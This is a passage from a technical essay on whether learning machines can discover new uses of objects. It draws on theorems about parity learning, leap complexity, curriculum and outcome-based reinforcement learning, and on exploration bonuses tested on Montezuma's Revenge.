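The mechanism is an algorithm with unlimited memory, yet nobody can say in general which variables an observer will need. This is a problem for the claim that algorithms are never unprestatable. Kauffman could reply that the complete list of switches was available from the start, whereas the biosphere has no such list. In Palessandro's terms, the row of switches is formally prestatable, because the list of variables is complete, but not dynamically prestatable, because nobody can determine which of them will matter. The argument against AI seems to depend on a failure of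 formal prestatability. Palessandro shows such a failure only by allowing every mathematically possible way of sorting infinitely many states, and most of these ways of sorting have no apparent physical meaning.

### What would show that a system had enlarged its possibilities

An experimenter could look for new distinctions inside a network. Suppose the network's internal states for two situations were nearly identical before training but clearly different afterwards, and it now acts differently in them. If suppressing the new difference also removed the new behavior, the network would have acquired a concept that it had not been using. The experimenter would have to decide beforehand what counts as "nearly identical".

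Such a result would show that the network was using more concepts, but not that the range of concepts it could represent had grown, because its weights could have taken their new values all along. Human learning rarely extends that range either. Someone who learns to hear the difference between two vowels must already have had a brain capable of learning it.

Another approach is to judge a system by what it produces. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish the observable qualities of a creative product from the process behind it. They argue that language-model agents are creative in the first sense, which they call functional. Roli and colleagues care about the process. They take seriously the objection that their argument might have no practical importance if nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation from real agency. They reply that their account explains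 more about living things, but this does not give an experimenter a test for a new affordance. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* notes that open-endedness in general is hard to measure formally.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter test of a system's products. Rediscovering a known result is weak evidence of creativity, because the answer may have been in the training data. For the strongest evidence, researchers give the system an unsolved problem and record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and all human contributions before anyone knows the result. They then check the answer with an independent experiment, observation or proof, and search papers, patents and databases to see whether it is new.

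The same procedure would work for affordances. Researchers could give a system a practical problem that nobody has solved using a given set of objects, record what the system had to work with, and test its proposal. A success would show that the system could find a new use for the objects even if its design already implied that use, though it would not settle whether the use was implicit.

### A formal argument about fixed systems

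In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that open-ended intelligence requires more than optimisation within a fixed representational space, and they propose a design for systems that extend their own concepts and purposes. Five of the seven authors work at the company GaiaLogic.

In part of their case, they assume that more experience never lowers the best performance a learner can reach, and that performance has an upper bound. It follows that performance levels off as long as the purpose stays the same. But these assumptions don't determine the level, which could be as high as getting every answer right.

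They also argue that a fixed purpose limits what a system can notice, and borrow an example about monkeys. The monkeys can physically strike stone and wood together, which would eventually produce fire, but they cannot recognise the value of doing so. This is a fair description of a missed affordance, but it does not show that a learner with a broad purpose, such as predicting whatever happens next, would miss the same things.

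Their main theorem concerns information. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million zeros have a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Let *H*ₙ be the complete history of a system's conceptual frameworks (their languages, axioms and rules of proof) after *n* extensions. The theorem has two main assumptions:

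- The system is closed. It has a fixed finite description, a fixed computable rule for changing state and a fixed starting state, and it receives nothing from outside.
- Each new framework adds a minimum amount of information that no short program could compute from the earlier frameworks. After allowing for a technical correction, the history gains at least *c* bits per extension, where *c* is greater than zero.

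The second assumption implies that

*K*(*H*ₙ) ≥ *K*(*H*₀) + *cn*.

But anyone with a description of a closed system can reconstruct its history by running it. If *A* is that description, then

*K*(*H*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*A*) + 2 log₂ *n* + a constant.

The lower limit grows in proportion to *n*, while the upper limit grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For large enough *n*, the lower limit exceeds the upper one, so no closed system can satisfy the assumption about novelty.

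The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on how it defines novelty. A closed computable system produces only what could be computed from its starting description, and the theorem's definition of novelty excludes anything that could be computed that way. Suppose a program derived consequences of Euclid's axioms forever and used a fixed rule to keep the ones that shortened later proofs. It might find theorems that no mathematician had thought of, but they would not be novel under this definition. A program that answered undecidable questions by tossing a physical coin could meet the definition, because the tosses would add incompressible information from outside, even though an observer would learn nothing from them.

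The limit can also be very distant. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each may have a description of about 16 trillion bits. If it added one bit of novelty per second, the two inequalities might not conflict for about 500,000 years, or about 500 years at a thousand bits per second. The proof also applies to evolutionary search and logical deduction as much as to gradient-based learning, so it does not support the middle claim that local improvement is worse than other algorithms.

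Hegelich and colleagues say that to sustain such novelty, at least one of four things must change: the system's language, its transition rules, its description of itself or the external information available to it. Changing the first three is not enough, because if a closed system rewrites its own language or rules by a fixed procedure, anyone can reconstruct the changes by running the system from the start. The system therefore needs new external information. They come close to saying this, since they apply the theorem to every individual physical agent, including people, and look for novelty in what agents receive from one another.

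They recognise that putting agents together is not enough, because a finite number of agents with finite memories form one larger finite system, which must eventually repeat itself if it is closed and deterministic. They therefore add a persistent external memory with no fixed size limit, comparable to human writing. They also want the agents to share enough concepts to communicate but to notice different things, so that they have something new to tell one another.

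Unlimited memory prevents the repetition but does not remove the limit on information, because a deterministic program still produces only what can be computed from its starting description. One agent's message can be new to another, but the group as a whole can gain information only from outside itself, for example through a measurement.

A robot with a force sensor can take such a measurement with every blow, so the theorem does not apply to a network that keeps learning from the readings. Nor does it apply to a language model during training, because the model keeps receiving text from outside. But *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* points out that a language model in training cannot influence what it observes next. The robot can, but it has to hit the engine block before its sensor can record anything about the block's hardness.

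## What learning theory proves about finding intermediate steps

Learning theorists have proved that, for certain problems, a program can fail to learn a solution by gradient descent even if it can represent the solution and has more than enough data to identify it. Their proofs make precise Kauffman and Roli's worry about unrewarded early steps. Partial progress goes unrewarded if a nearly correct solution scores no better, on average, than a completely wrong one. The standard example is learning to compute parity, which is whether a count is odd or even.

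### A problem without partial credit

Suppose a panel has 30 switches and a lamp, wired so that the lamp lights when an odd number of ten particular switches are on. A learner sees the lamp's state for many random switch settings and has to predict it for new ones. The learner isn't told which ten switches matter, and there are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten out of 30.

Suppose the learner gets nine of the ten switches right and one wrong. Its prediction will match the lamp whenever the missed switch and the wrongly included one are in the same position, which is exactly half the time. A guess that includes none of the right switches also matches half the time, as does a coin toss. Only the correct set does better, matching every time.

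Let *x*ᵢ be −1 if switch *i* is on and +1 if it is off. The lamp is then the product of the *x*ᵢ over the hidden set *S*, which is −1 exactly when an odd number of those switches are on. Multiplying this by the product for a guessed set *S*′ cancels every switch the two sets share, because *x*ᵢ² = 1. If *S*′ differs from *S*, the switches left over are random, so the result averages 0 and the guess has zero correlation with the lamp. The average is 1 only when *S*′ = *S*.

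Unlike the coconut robot, this learner gets feedback on every example, but the feedback does not help it rank one wrong set above another. A learner that tested whole sets one by one would need about 15 million guesses on average.

### Why the gradient carries almost no information

A neural network does not test one set at a time, so it might seem able to avoid this problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on which target is the right one. Let *H* be a collection of possible targets that have zero correlation with one another, and let *F*ₕ(*w*) be the average penalty at parameters *w* when the target is *h*. They proved that

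E‖∇*F*ₕ(*w*) − E∇*F*ₕ′(*w*)‖² ≤ *G*(*w*)² / |*H*|.

Here E is an average over targets drawn at random from *H*, |*H*| is the number of targets, and *G*(*w*) is an upper bound on how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. The left side measures how much the gradient for one target typically differs from the average gradient over all targets. If it is zero, the gradient is the same whichever target is correct.

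The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error penalty. The target then affects the gradient only through its correlations with fixed functions that describe how the output changes with each parameter. A fixed function cannot correlate strongly with many targets that are uncorrelated with one another, because its squared correlations with them add up to no more than its average square. With 30 million targets, the average squared correlation is at most one 30-millionth of that average square.

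Taking the square root shows that the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden switches typically has a size of at most *G*/5,481. A training program estimates the gradient from a batch of random examples, and the noise in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the batch size. A single gradient estimate would therefore need roughly 30 million examples for this part to stand out from the noise.

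Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on the parity of a random subset of *d* bits. The networks had a hidden layer of 10*d* neurons, enough to represent every such parity, but at around *d* = 30 they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. A larger network would not remove the difficulty, because the bound holds for any architecture. But the bound depends on the subset being random. If all 30 switches are known to count, there is no subset to find, and a suitable network can learn the task.

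Similar limits apply to many methods besides gradient descent. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner receives only averages over examples, such as how often the lamp is lit when switch 3 is on, and each average contains a small error. The gradient over a large batch is an average of this kind. Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that such a learner needs on the order of *n*ᵏ queries to find *k* hidden bits among *n*, even though about *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to identify them. Finding ten switches out of 30 takes at least 25 examples, because there are about 30 million possible sets of ten and 24 examples, at one bit each, can distinguish only 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

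Another algorithm, Gaussian elimination, solves the problem almost at once. It is the school method of solving equations by removing one unknown at a time. Each example gives an equation stating whether the number of wired switches in the "on" position is odd or even, and slightly more than 30 random examples will usually give enough independent equations. Parity therefore supports the middle claim, that local improvement can fail where other algorithms succeed, but not the strong claim. Gaussian elimination works only if the user already knows that the lamp follows a parity rule and the data are clean. If the lamp gives even a few wrong readings, computer scientists believe that every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*.

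The impossibility results also have an exception within gradient descent itself. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parities in a reasonable time with small enough batches and a carefully built starting network, even though that network contains no information about the hidden set. Gradients from very small batches reflect individual examples, so a specially designed network can use them to carry out a different algorithm. The impossibility results therefore apply to ordinary networks or to gradients with some noise, not to every use of gradient descent.

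Opening a coconut resembles the lamp problem only if an almost correct attempt gives no more sign of progress than a hopeless one. That seems unlikely for the blow itself, since a slightly weak blow may dent the shell or change its sound. It is more plausible for turning the block, if the robot is scored only on whether the nut is open.

### Progress that does not appear in the score

Barak and colleagues found that networks can learn smaller parities, with two to four hidden bits among up to 30. They tried 15 combinations of network type and size. Each combination solved every problem within 100,000 training steps in at least a fifth of the runs for some learning rate. In most cases, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly.

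A program that tried sets at random would produce the same kind of curve, but it would sometimes find the right one early. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. The time to success depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on which random examples it received. Widening the network also stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas a random search would keep getting faster as more guesses ran in parallel.

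In a five-switch version of the problem, the target is *x*₁*x*₂, and a single neuron outputs the weighted sum of its five inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the penalty is the negative of the output times the target. Averaged over all 32 switch settings, the slope of the penalty is −0.1875 for each of the first two weights and +0.0625 for each of the other three. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 therefore changes the first two weights to 1.1875 and the other three to 0.9375. A single neuron still cannot compute the parity, but the two switches that determine it now have the largest weights.

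This is possible because the neuron responds to all five switches together, so its output is slightly correlated with many products. The difference in slope shrinks quickly as the problem grows. For ten relevant switches out of 31, the same calculation gives slopes of about −0.000017 and +0.000007, and a program would need billions of examples to tell them apart reliably.

Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the error barely moved. They also proved, for a simplified network, that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training time before the network succeeds. A flat error is therefore weak evidence that a learner is making no progress.

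This helps the coconut robot only if its gradient is small but not zero. In the parity problem, every example has a label that can change the weights. If the robot's every attempt earns zero reward, further training has nothing to amplify until the robot succeeds at least once or learns something useful from another task.

### Staircases and leaps

Many problems do reveal their parts one at a time. Consider the target

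*f*(*x*) = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

At first a network can detect only *x*₁, because *f* has no correlation with *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone. Once it responds to *x*₁, it can lower its error by combining *x*₁ with *x*₂, and then both with *x*₃. With 30 variables, someone searching by hand would need at most 87 tests (30 + 29 + 28) to find the three terms in order. If the target were only *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, they might have to test all 4,060 sets of three.

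Functions like *f* are known as staircases. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how high the steps are. Let *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on be the sets of variables in the terms of a function of yes-or-no inputs. Its leap complexity is

Leap(*f*) = min over orderings of max over *i* of |*S*ᵢ ∖ (*S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ᵢ₋₁)|.

The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces, with the terms arranged in the order that makes this number smallest. The staircase above has a leap of 1. The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ has a leap of 4 because it introduces all four variables at once. Adding a halfway term, as in *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, reduces the leap to 2.

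Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with rare exceptions, the number of training steps needed to learn a function of a few hidden variables among *d* inputs grows like *d* to the power of the leap minus one, but never more slowly than *d* itself. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the halfway term would cut the number of steps from about a million to about 100. Abbe and colleagues have proved a version of the conjecture only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of gradient descent.

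In an experiment with 100 input variables, a network learned a target with four terms, which involved the first variable, the first five, the first nine and the first 14. The error fell in stages. The network learned the simplest term first, and quickly, although it was not set up to start there. It then spent long periods near saddles, where the error hardly changed, before learning each of the others.

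The earlier example of a robot that needs eight correct actions in a row has a similar structure. If a signal came after every second action, the robot would have to get two right at once, which takes about 100 tries per pair and 400 in all. That is more than the 80 it needs with a signal after every action, but far fewer than the 100 million it needs with a signal only at the end. The robot can therefore learn without a signal at every step, as long as the gaps between signals are short enough to cross by chance.

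Results on leap complexity do not establish whether real affordances have short gaps between useful steps. In a staircase function, the target contains the easier terms, so the learner gains something from each one it finds. Kauffman's swim bladder seems to have been similar, since a partly filled lung already gave a fish some control over its depth. But a robot gains nothing just by turning an engine block.

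### Teaching the steps

A teacher can reward intermediate steps when the environment does not. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to split a parity into a tree of smaller ones. With ten hidden bits, the learner multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the results, and so on, for a total of nine multiplications in four rounds. During training, the learner receives the correct value of every intermediate product. Each product involves only two earlier values, so testing every possible pair for each of the nine products would take at most 5,079 tests instead of 30 million.

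*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves how much labels for the intermediate steps help when half of the *d* input bits are relevant. A fairly simple network trained with these labels can reach any desired accuracy in a number of updates that grows polynomially with *d*, but without them its error almost certainly stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

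Intermediate steps also help when there is no hidden set to find. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn the parity of all the input bits. A transformer that learns to write the running parity after each bit has a much better guarantee of learning the task than one that learns only from the final answer.

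Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar gap with images. Each example consisted of several small images of a sloping line, and the network had to work out whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Some networks learned only from the final answer, while others also learned from the slope of each line. As the number of images per example grew, the networks with only the final answer stopped making progress, even with 20,000 training steps, while the others did far better with only 2,500.

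A teacher who can label the steps toward cracking a coconut already knows how to crack one, so a robot that learns from those labels has not discovered the use for itself. But people could instead label more general skills, such as gripping, lifting and striking, without having coconuts or engine blocks in mind. The robot would then have to find only the right combination of skills, which is much easier than finding every movement at once.

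### Starting with easier cases

Easier examples can also make parity learnable without labels for intermediate steps. If only one of the 30 switches is on, the lamp shows whether that switch belongs to the hidden set, so 30 such examples, one for each switch, reveal the whole set. Slightly harder examples can also help. Suppose each switch is on with a probability of 5%. The lamp is then lit 69% of the time when a relevant switch is on, but 33% of the time when an irrelevant one is. Both figures would be 50% if each switch were on half the time.

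*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) uses this idea to prove that a two-layer network can learn *k* hidden bits with computation that grows as a fixed power of the number of inputs, if it trains on suitable easy examples before the ordinary ones. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that, when the gradients are noisy, a network can learn some parities in fewer training steps if it receives the easy examples first than if it receives the same mixture in random order. Nobody has proved that random order requires more steps for gradient descent without added noise, but researchers do not expect ordinary networks to be an exception.

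For the robot, an easy case might be a nut with a thin shell, or a coconut that is already cracked. Unlike labels, these don't require anyone to know the solution to the hard case, so someone could give the robot many kinds of nuts simply because they were available. But attempts to open them have to succeed and fail for the same reasons as attempts to open coconuts, or practice will teach the robot the wrong thing.

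### Tasks in which every small part looks uninformative

The parity theorems concern a target drawn at random from a large family, so they might not apply to a world with only one engine block and one set of physical laws. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the difficulty of single, fixed tasks. It defines a task's globality as the smallest number of input items that a learner who knows how often each item occurs in the input must consider together to get any appreciable information about the answer.

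The paper's main example uses an unordered list of links between points. The links form either two separate loops of *n* points each or one loop of 2*n* points, and the learner has to determine whether two marked points are connected. Any *n* − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps when *n* was seven or more.

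Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if a task's globality stays constant as the task grows. They call the negative half, that it can't do so when globality grows, the globality barrier. They proved this half for a version of the task with either one loop or three, and extended the proof to transformers that can write intermediate results on a scratchpad but get no guidance about what to write. In their experiments, transformers trained on useful intermediate steps overcame the barrier. When the steps applied one rule repeatedly, transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits could also handle parities of 50 to 55 bits.

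Learning that an engine block can break a coconut seems easier than the loop task, because the block's hardness is informative on its own. Hard things break other things in many situations, so a robot can learn that part of the solution separately. A use that depended on ten properties, none of which made a difference without the other nine, would be closer to the loop task. The proof also assumes that training starts from random weights, whereas a network that has learned other things may already compute useful intermediate results.

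### When a reward for the final answer teaches the steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that, under certain conditions, a reward for the final answer can teach a transformer which steps to write. In their task, the transformer receives a starting point and, in any order, the links of two chains of *n* points each. It has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point after another and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if that is the correct end and 0 otherwise, regardless of which points it wrote before.

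Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve long versions of this task in a single step. Even a one-layer transformer can solve it by following the links one at a time, but it could also earn the reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain for a very long time before reaching the end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that the transformer starts with a slight preference for moving forward along a link instead of backward, and that it sometimes jumps to the other chain. Let *c* be the share of training examples that start within some fixed distance of the end. The theorem says that after a training time of order

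*n*² / (*c*ε²),

every step goes forward with a probability of at least 1 − ε, even on longer examples than those in training. It also requires that the remaining examples be fairly long, a condition they think is only a by-product of the proof.

If the training examples all start a substantial fraction of the chain away from the end, the transformer's behavior instead stays within ε of its initial behavior for a training time of at least ε²*e*^(κ*n*), where κ is a positive constant. To see why, suppose each step has a 20% chance of jumping to a random point. A path of three steps avoids any jump 51% of the time, but a path of 50 steps does so only about once in 70,000 tries. After a jump, the transformer is equally likely to finish on either chain. As in the lamp problem, half of the answers are right, but the reward carries no information about the steps before the jump.

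The proofs cover only a simple one-layer transformer under idealised training. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with a standard language model and systems of arithmetic equations. Training on hard problems alone led to 52.9% accuracy on them, compared with 96.2% after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Training on only very easy problems did not work either.

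*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves a related theorem about parity. A model first learns to imitate a mixture of long examples that include the intermediate steps and short ones that give only the answer. It performs well only after further training with reinforcement learning. In the proof, the reward depends on the written steps as well as the answer.

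Rewarding only the answer could have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of the model's responses contain the steps and are always right, while the other 90% are guesses that are right half the time. If the model trains only on its correct responses, the share with steps rises to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 93% after seven. The reward does not have to identify the steps, but the model must already produce them sometimes.

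Trainers can also make easy examples out of hard ones. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a method that shows a model most of a correct solution, rewards it for completing the rest, and gradually shows it less. On a chain of parities, this method succeeded with amounts of data on which ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning failed. A trainer could likewise start the robot with the coconut already above the corner of the block, then gradually start it from earlier points in the task.

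But only someone who knows the solution can choose such starting points. For a use nobody knows, the easy cases have to arise by chance, for example when a robot drops a ripe fruit on something hard and it splits. Roli and colleagues allow for such accidents but deny that the robot could recognise their importance. The theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues partly answers this objection, because its learner does not have to recognise anything. Actions that led to success become more likely, and the learner can then extend them to cases where it would have almost no chance of succeeding by luck. It is still unclear how often chance produces cases that are both easy enough and similar enough to the hard one.

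### Is it intractable to learn human-like behavior from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the much broader argument that no practical method, present or future, can produce a human-like AI by learning from human behavior. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and unrestricted access to every possible learning method.

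Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of situations and human responses. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, *B* is the set of possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ contains the behaviors that a person might show in situation *s*. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

For instance, if two out of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, random choice succeeds 2% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Her method can also fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success is at least δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

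The theorem states that this problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is intractable. Any method's running time must grow faster than every fixed power of *n*, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution. The proof relies on Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In that problem, the input is a set of examples of *n*-bit strings with yes-or-no labels, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size labels every string correctly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)), where δ is here a constant between 0 and 1. The task is to decide which is true. With *n* = 1,000 and δ = ½, the margin over a coin toss is about 3 in 10 billion.

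The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and run the learning method on them many times.
2. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
3. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance in at least one of the runs. If none exists, no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than chance, so the test will not find one. The test would take a reasonable amount of time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

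Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, so the proof needs a learning method that works for all such patterns. Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works for human behavior, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A method could exploit this structure to learn human behavior and still fail on the strings in Hirahara's problem.

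Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would work with "human behavior" replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify years ago. It would even work for sorting images into bright and dark ones, which is easy. The mistake is like calling one logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles.

Van Rooij and colleagues reply that their proof allows only distributions that an efficient process could generate, not completely arbitrary ones. If human thinking is an efficient computation, human behavior belongs to that class. Guerzhoy answers that this class still includes much that has nothing to do with people, such as responses produced by a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. A proof about human behavior would need a mathematical description of what distinguishes that behavior from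 the rest of the class, and nobody has one.

People can carry out almost any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, but Guerzhoy notes that they usually do so with pen and paper. If the data included what they wrote down, the learning problem might become much easier, as parity does when the learner is given the intermediate products. People's ability to carry out these algorithms may therefore not be enough to repair the proof.

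The objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. It leaves only a weaker, older result, that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program can produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that present systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, but their errors could still be rare. If a system failed on 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bits, and all strings were equally likely, it would fail less than once in 10³⁰ tries.

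Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines cannot learn human-like behavior. Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on the robot, because it has to open a coconut but does not have to do it the way a person would.

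## Exploration when the reward comes only at the end

The coconut robot in Roli and colleagues' argument earns nothing until a nut opens. To see what gradient descent can do with such a reward, let *w* be a network's parameters and let π(*a* | *o*; *w*) be its policy, which gives the probability of each action *a* after an observation *o*. Training should increase *J*(*w*), the average total reward *R* of an attempt. The policy-gradient formula gives the slope:

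∇*J*(*w*) = E[*R* Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ; *w*)].

The average reward is a sum over all possible attempts, with each attempt's reward multiplied by its probability. The slope of a probability *P* equals *P* times the slope of log *P*, so the slope of the average reward is itself an average over attempts, of the reward times the slope of log *P*. The logarithm of an attempt's probability splits into one term for each action and one for each response of the world. The world's terms drop out of the slope because they do not depend on *w*, so a robot can use the formula without knowing any physics. The reward does not need a slope either. It can depend only on whether a nut is open or closed, because the average still changes smoothly as the policy does.

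In practice, a program estimates the slope from *N* sampled attempts:

*ĝ* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *R*ᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ᵢₜ | *o*ᵢₜ; *w*).

When an attempt earns 1, the update makes every action in it more likely, including the useless ones. If every attempt earns 0, the gradient estimate is zero and the parameters do not change. Many programs subtract the batch's average reward from each *R*ᵢ to reduce noise, but that makes no difference here because the average is also 0.

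### A lock with ten steps

Suppose a lock opens after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. Blind guessing succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts.

The true gradient is tiny but not zero. If one parameter sets the preference for each option and all options start out equally likely, the slope for each correct option is 0.75/1,048,576, or about 0.0000007. But with 1,000 attempts per batch, only about one batch in a thousand will contain a success, and in all the others the estimated gradient is zero. This differs from the parity problem, where there is a signal but it is much smaller than the noise.

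If the learner can save its place at the furthest correct step and return there, it needs four tries per step on average, or about 40 in all. If it also avoids repeating failed options, it needs about 25.

This learner has to recognise when it has reached a new situation, but it does not have to know the combination or be told that a choice was right. Recognising new situations is enough if there are ten doors in a row, with each correct choice opening the next and each wrong one leading back to the start, because anything new is then also further along. If every choice, right or wrong, led to a different-looking corridor, there would be 1,398,101 places to save, most of them useless. If the lock showed no sign of progress until it opened, the learner would have no intermediate situations to save.

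How much of the answer this gives away depends on how the designers define a new situation. If they define it as "one more correct choice than before", they have given away most of the answer. A definition such as "the camera picture looks different" gives away much less, but the method then works only where visible changes and progress tend to go together. Tipping an engine block changes the picture, but so does turning on a lamp while the block stays upright.

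### Rewards for reaching something new

A program can also give itself a reward for exploring, called an intrinsic reward. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the learner receives *e*ₜ + *i*ₜ at each step, where *e*ₜ is the reward from the task and *i*ₜ is the intrinsic reward. The policy-gradient formula stays the same, but *R* is now seldom zero.

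One bonus shrinks as the learner revisits a situation. A bonus of 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. At the lock, the bonus for the first door would soon be small while the bonus for the fourth was still large, so the policy would shift toward the choices that lead to the fourth door. Camera pictures almost never repeat exactly, so programs that learn from images often use pseudo-counts. These programs fit a model of how likely each picture is and treat a picture as rare if seeing it once changes the model a lot.

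Another bonus comes from prediction error. Before the robot acts, a network predicts what its sensors will show next, and the squared error becomes the bonus. Gradient descent then trains the network on what happened, so the same event produces a smaller bonus next time. A robot that has never struck the engine block will predict the force badly, and the bonus will make it more likely to strike the block again until its predictions improve. But some events never become predictable. For a fair coin scored 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25, so a robot could keep getting bonuses forever by tossing coins. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that never stops watching a screen full of static.

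Learning progress avoids this trap by paying for a fall in the error instead of the error itself. If the robot's error in predicting the sound of a struck nut falls from 0.8 to 0.5, it earns 0.3. The coin earns nothing, because the error stays at 0.25. Burda and colleagues note that such measures take a lot of computing, and propose a cheaper method called random network distillation. A network *f* with random, fixed parameters turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers, and a second network *f̂* learns to reproduce them. The bonus is

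‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖².

The numbers *f* outputs are arbitrary, but *f̂* reproduces them badly for unfamiliar observations and better for familiar ones. Predicting them involves no chance, because *f* always gives the same output for the same input.

Empowerment rewards control over what happens next. In a situation *s*, it equals

max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*S*′; *A* | *s*),

where *A* is the action, *S*′ is the next situation, and *I* measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. If four actions have four different, certain results, the empowerment is 2 bits. If they have only two different results between them, it is 1 bit. In front of a screen of static it is zero, because no action affects the static. A program that estimates empowerment from what it has already observed cannot credit the engine block with opening nuts until a nut has opened at least once.

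People choose these bonuses, as they do any score, but none is defined in terms of coconuts or corners. Roli and colleagues ask how a robot could know which of its movements will turn out to matter. A robot with such a bonus doesn't need to know, because it tries them all, and the bonus for each fades as the movement becomes familiar. However, in a world with many irrelevant novelties, the robot will spend most of its time on them.

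### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, researchers tested these ideas on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character collects keys and treasure while avoiding skulls and laser gates. Rewards can be hundreds of actions apart, and the first level has 24 rooms. Burda and colleagues report that a program acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Even so, programs without a special exploration method could reach about 2,500 points.

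In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues added pseudo-counts to a standard program that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In its best attempt, the program explored 15 rooms and scored 6,600 points. Random network distillation raised the average score to 8,152 in 2018, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. One longer run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500.

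Burda and colleagues also trained programs on the bonus alone, without the game's score. These programs still found more than half of the rooms, and some scored as many as 6,700 points, because a player needs keys to open doors and see what is behind them. This is a clear case of a learner taking intermediate steps without reward from the task. The noisy-TV problem also occurred in practice. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so a program with a bonus for prediction error could not predict whether its next step would take it through the door between two rooms. It kept moving back and forth between them and averaged 400 points.

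Random network distillation usually failed at a task that takes more foresight, saving keys for later doors. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key disappears after one use. To finish the level, the player must leave two easy doors closed, although opening them earns points at once, and save the keys for two doors further on. The program usually failed because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

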